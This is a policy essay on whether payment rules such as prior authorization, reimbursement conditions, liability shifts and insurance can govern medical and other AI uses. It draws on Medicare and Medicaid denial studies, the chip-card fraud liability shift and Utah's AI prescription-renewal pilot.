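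Medicare Advantage plans require prior approval for more care in disadvantaged counties. *Prior Authorization Requirements in Medicare Advantage and County Social Vulnerability* (2026) compared 2,945 counties. In the tenth that fared worst on poverty, education and similar measures, plans required approval for an average of 93.5% of Medicare-covered services, weighted by cost, compared with 86.3% in the best-off tenth. The share of plans requiring approval for psychiatric care was 92% in the worst-off tenth, compared with 75% in the best-off.

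Premiums were lower in worse-off counties, falling from $29 a month in the best-off to $8 in the worst-off. Some people may be accepting more paperwork to save about $250 a year. That could be a reasonable choice for someone who rarely needs care, but it is a worse one for someone with a serious mental illness. The study counted broad categories of service, so it can't show how often patients in poor counties had to ask for approval.

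Medicare had begun to require data on this question. Rules from 2023 and 2024 made each Medicare Advantage plan analyse every year how its prior authorization affected members with social risk factors, which CMS defined as receiving a low-income subsidy, having a disability, or being eligible for both Medicare and Medicaid. In November 2025 CMS proposed dropping the requirement, according to ASTRO's *CY 2027 Proposed Rule Rescinds Utilization Management Analysis* (2025). The final rule dropped it in April 2026, and the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, regretted the change. CMS is separately testing data collection by plan and by service, and expects to require these data from all plans in 2027.

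### Doctors who stop taking patients

Denial figures don't include patients whom no doctor will see, because those patients have no claims to deny. *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away* (Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2024) measured how billing disputes affect doctors' willingness to treat people on Medicaid, using records of the exchanges between doctors and insurers over each claim. An earlier version covered about 90 million visits from 2013 to 2015, and insurers initially refused to pay for at least one service in 25% of Medicaid claims, according to Physician's Weekly.

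The researchers found that doctors lost 18% of their Medicaid revenue to uncollected payments and the cost of pursuing these claims, compared with 4.7% for Medicare and 2.4% for commercial insurance. If Medicare pays $100 for a visit and Medicaid pays $75, the doctor keeps about $95 from Medicare and $62 from Medicaid after these losses, so the gap grows from $25 to about $34.

Dunn and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to refuse Medicaid patients in states where Medicaid was harder to bill. Billing difficulty explained as much of the variation in doctors' willingness to treat these patients as fees did. Because doctors may differ from state to state, the study relied on doctors who moved between states and on practices with offices on both sides of a state border.

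States could also attract doctors to Medicaid by reducing the income they lose to billing problems. Cutting the loss on Medicaid claims from 18% to Medicare's 4.7% would be worth as much to a doctor as a 16% increase in fees. But the study covers every kind of billing problem, including clerical errors, so it doesn't show how many doctors leave because of utilization review alone.

Denials also fall more heavily on the clinics and hospitals that serve poor patients. *Variation in medical claim denials* (Weinreb and Landon, 2026) analysed 234 million claims from 2019 and defined safety-net providers as the fifth of providers with the highest share of low-income patients. The table gives the share of claims, by value, that insurers refused at first and the share they had still not paid after any appeal.

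| Type of claim | First refusal, safety-net | First refusal, others | Final refusal, safety-net | Final refusal, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and other clinicians | 13.6% | 9.2% | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| Hospital inpatient | 18.3% | 14.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Hospital outpatient | 13.3% | 12.9% | 5.6% | 6.3% |

On $1 million of claims for doctors' services, a safety-net practice loses $73,000, compared with $45,000 for another practice. The $28,000 difference would pay part of a billing clerk's salary. Without the clerk, the practice may make more mistakes and lose more claims the next year.

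Medicaid's high denial rate accounts for only part of the difference, because safety-net providers still fared worse after the researchers adjusted for the mix of insurers. These providers may have weaker billing departments or less power to negotiate terms. Their patients also move in and out of Medicaid more often, which leaves insurance details out of date. Or the providers may deliver more low-value care, in which case some of the denials are justified. The data don't record why insurers refused each claim.

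Large health systems have more leverage over insurers than solo doctors do. Several have left insurers' networks during contract disputes, citing high denial rates, and an insurer that loses a major hospital may also lose customers. A solo doctor who leaves poses little threat to the insurer, but her patients have to find another doctor.

The same paperwork also costs small practices more. If requests take five hours a week, a practice that gives them to a clerk at $25 an hour spends $125. A psychiatrist who works alone and could earn $150 an hour seeing patients gives up $750 by doing the requests herself. Yaver points out that psychiatrists often work in small practices, as do many Black and Hispanic doctors, who are more likely to treat Black and Hispanic patients. She expects these patients to wait longer for approvals, but she hasn't yet found a way to study this. Small rural practices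 have the same problem, though there is little direct evidence about them.

### Where paid-for AI goes

A hospital's size also affects whether it can afford AI tools. In the earlier example, a hospital paid $20 a scan for software and received $25. Suppose it also spends $50,000 a year to connect and maintain the software. With 50,000 scans a year, it still gains $200,000. A rural hospital with 5,000 scans loses $25,000 at the same price per scan. A fixed yearly payment to small hospitals would correct this better than a higher price per scan, which would mostly benefit large ones.

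Early use of medical AI fits this pattern. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2024), Wu, Wu, Theodorou and colleagues searched 11 billion claims for billing codes created for AI. Use was much more likely in postal areas that were urban, had higher incomes, or had an academic medical centre. The FDA had authorized just over 500 AI devices at the time, about a third of today's number. Only two kinds, software for assessing coronary artery disease and software for detecting eye damage from diabetes, had passed 10,000 claims.

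The payment system may not be the cause, because academic centres tend to adopt new technology early whoever pays for it. The study can't separate the effect of a billing code from the effect of having specialists and money. Access to the eye software still matters, because it can spot the damage without an eye doctor and so should be most useful where eye doctors are scarce.

*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures, covering 16 million privately insured adults. Paid uses of AI in this group rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, and three-quarters of all uses over the period were of one kind of heart scan analysis. Only about one adult in 1,900 had received any of these services. Of the patients whose location was known, 89% lived in metropolitan areas, compared with roughly 86% of all Americans, so these data show little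 sign of a rural gap. But they leave out people on Medicaid and people without insurance, who are the most likely to miss out.

Patients aren't harmed by missing out on an AI tool that doesn't work, and a billing code is weak evidence that a tool works. Unequal access matters most for tools with good evidence that they work.

### Bans and licences ration too

Defenders of payment rules can reply that prohibitions also favour people with money. Under Illinois's ban on AI therapy, a wealthy resident can still pay a human therapist, while someone who used a cheap app because she couldn't afford a therapist may end up with nothing. Requiring a radiologist to read every scan may cause the longest waits at hospitals that struggle to recruit radiologists. People who can afford to travel can also buy a banned service in another state.

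Patients can get around a payment rule more directly than a ban, by paying for the care themselves. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults. Three in ten of those with a prior authorization denial said it had cost them or their household more money, in some cases because they paid for the care themselves. If Medicare stopped covering the $1,000 analysis of plaque in the heart's arteries, a patient with savings could still buy it in her own state. If her state banned it, she would also have to pay to travel elsewhere. The ban would exclude more people, but the poorest patients would go without under either rule.

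Whether it is unfair to refuse payment for a service rather than ban it depends on what the service does. If the service is harmful, a ban protects people of any income who can't tell that it is harmful, while a refusal to pay protects only those who can't afford to buy it themselves. If the service is useful, a refusal to pay does less damage overall than a ban but leaves a wider gap between rich and poor.

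### Can AI-written appeals close the gap?

Patients can now use AI to write their appeals, and press articles such as *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) encourage them to. There is little direct evidence yet on whether this helps poorer patients catch up, but the reasons people give for not appealing suggest it could. About half of those with denials in the Commonwealth Fund's survey had not appealed, and many of them doubted that it would make a difference, weren't sure they had the right, or didn't know whom to contact. A chatbot can quickly answer those questions and draft the letter.

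But the people who already appeal may be the first to use the new tools. Suppose 20% of low-income patients and 29% of high-income patients appeal, a gap like the one Yaver found. If AI doubles both rates, to 40% and 58%, twice as many low-income patients have their cases heard, but the gap grows from 9 points to 18. It would shrink only if AI raised the rate among low-income patients by more points than the rate among high-income patients.

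Insurers may respond as well. Horný and Hoagland (2026), in *Health Insurance Claim Denials*, argue that automation has made it much cheaper for insurers to issue denials they later have to reverse, which could lead to more doubtful denials. Patients with good software might get the extra denials reversed, while other patients would be left with them.

Appeals software could do more for poor patients if their doctors used it, because the patients would then not need free time or knowledge of the rules. Safety-net clinics have the most denials to contest, so they would gain the most from it, but they have the least money to buy it.

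## Whether the evidence from medicine applies to other uses of AI

Prior authorization is mostly meant to save money, and the patient who wanted the treatment is most at risk from a wrong decision. AI governance is mostly meant to prevent harm, sometimes to people who never used the software. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, says it lost $24 million in sales in 2024 because Google's AI search summaries made false claims about it, including that a state attorney general was suing it. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) reports that the company sued Google for $110 million. The people who searched paid Google nothing, so no payer could have withheld money until the summaries improved.

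AI governance needs payment rules both to limit how much people do and to make them more careful, but the medical studies also give much weaker evidence for the second effect than for the first. Approval requirements sharply reduced ambulance rides and the use of restricted drugs, while refusing to pay for hospital infections barely changed infection rates.

### Five conditions for a payment rule

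A payment rule should work best when five conditions hold. There is evidence from medicine on each, though some of it comes from cases where the condition did not hold.

1. Someone other than the user pays. Low-income Medicare patients paid almost nothing for covered drugs, so an approval requirement had a large effect on what they took. By contrast, hospitals buy billing software whether or not Medicare pays for it.
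2. The payer loses when harm occurs. A vendor in Medicare's WISeR pilot keeps its fee for a refusal that stands, even if the patient later needs surgery that costs Medicare more than the injection would have.
3. Someone can observe the results. Researchers could count dialysis sessions, so they could tell that patients who lost ambulance rides still reached the clinic. Medicare sees how ill a patient is mainly through diagnosis codes, and plans record more of them when they raise payments.
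4. The responsible party can pay. Ambulance companies had few assets, and prosecutions reduced payments for rides much less than withholding the money in advance did.
5. The harm can be repaired. A hospital could win back the money for a stay that an auditor wrongly rejected. But when Maine's approval rule led people with schizophrenia to stop treatment, a later approval could not undo a relapse.

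Not every payment rule needs all five. A reimbursement condition needs a payer, and liability needs a defendant who can pay damages, but neither needs both. Insurance can supply both the payer and the money for damages, as long as the insurer can tell careful customers from careless ones.

### Four uses of AI compared

| Condition | AI that reads scans | Driverless cars | Chatbots used for therapy | Frontier models and catastrophes |
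|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the user pays | Mostly: Medicare or an insurer pays for the scan | Partly: an insurer pays for crashes, unless the operator does | Rarely: the user pays, or nobody does | Rarely: customers pay, while outsiders bear much of the risk |
| The payer loses when harm occurs | Partly: late treatment costs more, but another insurer may pay for it | Yes: every crash costs it money | No: there is usually no payer | Only up to the limit of any insurance |
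| Results can be observed | Partly: a missed tumour may take years to appear | Yes: crashes are hard to hide | Poorly: conversations are private | Not in advance, except through smaller incidents |
| The responsible party can pay | Hospitals usually can, small vendors may not | Large operators can | Large developers can, small apps often can't | No |
| The harm can be repaired | Sometimes: late treatment may still work | Damage to cars, yes; deaths, no | Not if the user dies | No |

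Software that reads medical scans is the use closest to the medical evidence. The main difficulty is the delay before anyone notices a mistake. Suppose the software misses a tumour, and three years later the patient's treatment costs $60,000 more than it would have if the tumour had been found on the scan. If 15% of a plan's members leave each year, the patient has a 61% chance of still being a member, so the plan's expected share of the extra cost is about $37,000. Traditional Medicare keeps most of its members for longer, so it has more reason to demand accurate software.

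For ordinary crashes, driverless cars meet the conditions best, even if the operator has no outside insurer. Payment rules are less useful for a specific fault that hasn't hurt anyone yet, such as Waymo's trouble with closed construction zones.

Frontier models fail nearly every test when the harm is a catastrophe. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to nuclear power, where the damage could also exceed "any industry's ability to compensate". The paper notes that the American cap on nuclear liability helps victims get paid quickly but does not limit the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds the problem of "charity hazard", in which a firm takes less care because it expects the government to rescue it.

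Kierans and colleagues note that a developer may also use its most advanced models internally for long periods before selling them. During that time, there are no customer payments for those models that a rule could withhold.

But the same model can write a florist's advertisements, and a contract or ordinary insurance can deal with mistakes in those. The conditions therefore apply to each kind of harm a model can do, so a government may need different rules for different uses of one model.

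### When there is no third-party payer

People who confide in a general chatbot typically use it free or pay for a subscription. They don't ask a health insurer to cover it, so an insurer can't discourage them by refusing.

The developer can still be held liable, but only if someone connects the harm to the chatbot and sues. Insurers could then press the developer to add safeguards, but some would rather not cover the risk.

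A government could create a payer by having public programmes cover therapy software that has done well in trials. Coverage might attract some users, but it wouldn't penalise the untested alternatives. If 1,000 people were using a general chatbot for therapy and 300 switched to the covered app, the other 700 would be no safer. When the general chatbot is free, the covered app can't attract them by being cheaper, so it would have to work better or doctors would have to recommend it.

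App stores handle many subscription payments and, like payers in medicine, could demand evidence of safety before accepting a therapy app. But a store that earns a commission on each subscription loses money by turning an app away and usually loses little when a user comes to harm, so it has much less reason than those payers to use this power carefully.

### How card networks shifted the cost of fraud

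Payment cards are a test case from outside medicine. American cards used to rely on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy onto a counterfeit card. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, so a stolen code is nearly useless. But banks had to issue chip cards and shops had to buy terminals that could read them, and neither gained much unless the other acted too.

In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced a new rule for in-person fraud, starting in October 2015. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop had no chip terminal, the shop would bear the loss instead of the bank. The bank would still pay if both or neither had the technology, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* described the rule to businesses as "not a mandate". A shop that didn't install a chip terminal faced no penalty except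 the cost of the fraud.

The rule met all five conditions. Banks and shops, rather than cardholders, paid for most fraud, and whoever paid lost money directly. Disputed purchases left a record, most businesses could afford the sums involved, and a refund repaired most of the harm.

Suppose a store takes $10 million a year in card payments at its tills, loses 9 cents per $100 to counterfeit cards, and can prevent all of those losses by buying ten terminals at $500 each. It would spend $5,000 once and save $9,000 a year. A small shop that takes $200,000 a year would save only $180 a year and need almost three years to recover the cost of one terminal. Switching was even harder for petrol stations. American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* reports that the card networks moved the stations' deadline from 2017 to 2020 because converting the pumps would be slow and expensive.

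Businesses still adopted chips quickly. The share of in-person payments that used a chip card at a chip terminal rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards. Visa (2019) counted 3.7 million merchant locations accepting chip cards in June 2019, up from 392,000 in September 2015.

Visa also reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at merchants that had upgraded and by 62% at all American merchants. Visa had helped design the rule, and central bank data give a less favourable picture. The Kansas City Fed's figures for ordinary debit cards show counterfeit losses in cents per $100 of in-person spending:

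| Debit network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Networks that traditionally require a PIN | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

On the Visa-type networks, the early gain had disappeared by 2021. One likely reason is that chip cards still had a magnetic stripe. A criminal can copy the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal may read the stripe instead. The bank generally bears the resulting loss, so the shop has little reason to refuse the card. In Australia and France, counterfeit losses were only about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021. Many countries had introduced PINs along with chips, and some governments had pushed or required the change.

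Some fraud also seems to have moved online. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that counterfeit card fraud fell from $3.05 billion in 2015 to $2.62 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, most of it online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud stayed at about 13.5 cents per $100.

The new rule probably caused only part of that rise. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) shows that the rate of remote debit fraud rose no faster just after the change than just before it. Remote spending on the Visa-type debit networks also grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, so the amount of fraud would have grown even if the fraud rate had stayed constant.

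Cardholders have ended up paying more for fraud, although they had no say in which terminals shops bought. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* reports that total fraud losses on debit cards from large banks rose from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023, and that cardholders' share of those losses rose from less than 2% to 21.8%. The Kansas City Fed found no change in consumer protection rules that would explain the increase up to 2021.

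The card networks' rule made liability depend on having a chip terminal, and businesses bought chip terminals. Hospitals similarly adopted electronic records when the government paid them to. If a law made hospitals pay for AI errors only when they lacked a particular safeguard, most would probably buy the safeguard, and the errors it didn't catch would continue.

### Utah's prescription pilot

A government can also combine a permit with insurance. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, calls Utah the first state to let a chatbot renew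 prescriptions without a doctor, although at first a doctor had to approve every renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule.
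3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the first threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug and the patient's fee as $4.

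These reviews can detect common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.24%, or 240 serious errors per 100,000 patients.

The choice of drugs therefore matters. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot excludes higher-risk drugs and those that need regular laboratory monitoring. But the agreement's list includes apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding, and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors check with blood tests. The software is supposed to ask patients whether they have had the appropriate tests, but they may not know or remember.

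About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where the software and a doctor disagreed. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to mislead the system. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so the results couldn't show how safe the software would be alone. The state also had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

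On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. The board argued that it was better placed to judge the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). State officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because doctors were still reviewing every decision. They also noted that the board's role was advisory. The doctors' reviews address the concern about present safety, but not the board's objection to letting the software work alone later.

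The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's health records. Access would help when patients can't remember a test result or don't know that it has changed. The memo weighed this benefit against what doctors usually know when they renew a prescription, which is the right comparison if many doctors renew without seeing the full record either.

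Michelle Mello, the Stanford professor who studied insurers' use of AI, considers most of the roughly 190 drugs low-risk. She worries more that approval of one narrow use will quickly lead to others, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Utah has already approved a second company.

### What the permit and the insurance each do

Doctronic says its malpractice policy explicitly covers its AI. Its state permit limits which drugs the software may renew and requires doctors to check the software's work before anyone is hurt. The company must also send the state monthly data on how often doctors agree with the software, and the state can end the pilot at any time, for any reason. An insurer could demand some of these safeguards, but cancelling the policy wouldn't by itself make the service illegal.

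Insurance can compensate an injured patient, but the permit doesn't. Utah's agreement preserves the patient's right to sue Doctronic and protects the state from the cost of claims. The state also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, so the company's ability to pay matters more than usual. Yet the agreement requires only adequate "financial resources" and doesn't list malpractice insurance among the company's obligations. The state could make a minimum amount of malpractice coverage a condition of the permit.

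Even then, a malpractice policy pays only what the policyholder owes. Mello says courts haven't decided whether a company like Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. If they decide it has less, an injured patient could lose her case even though the company is fully insured.

Insurance could also reveal dangers too rare for the state's reviews to find. Suppose one renewal in 100,000 leads to a $1 million claim. The doctors reviewing the first 1,250 patients would probably never see such a case, but the expected cost is $10 per renewal, more than the $4 fee. An insurer that charged the full cost would force Doctronic to raise its price, drop the riskiest drugs or stop. But the insurer would learn the rate only after patients had been injured and made claims, whereas a doctor who checks renewals before the pharmacy fills them can stop a bad one.
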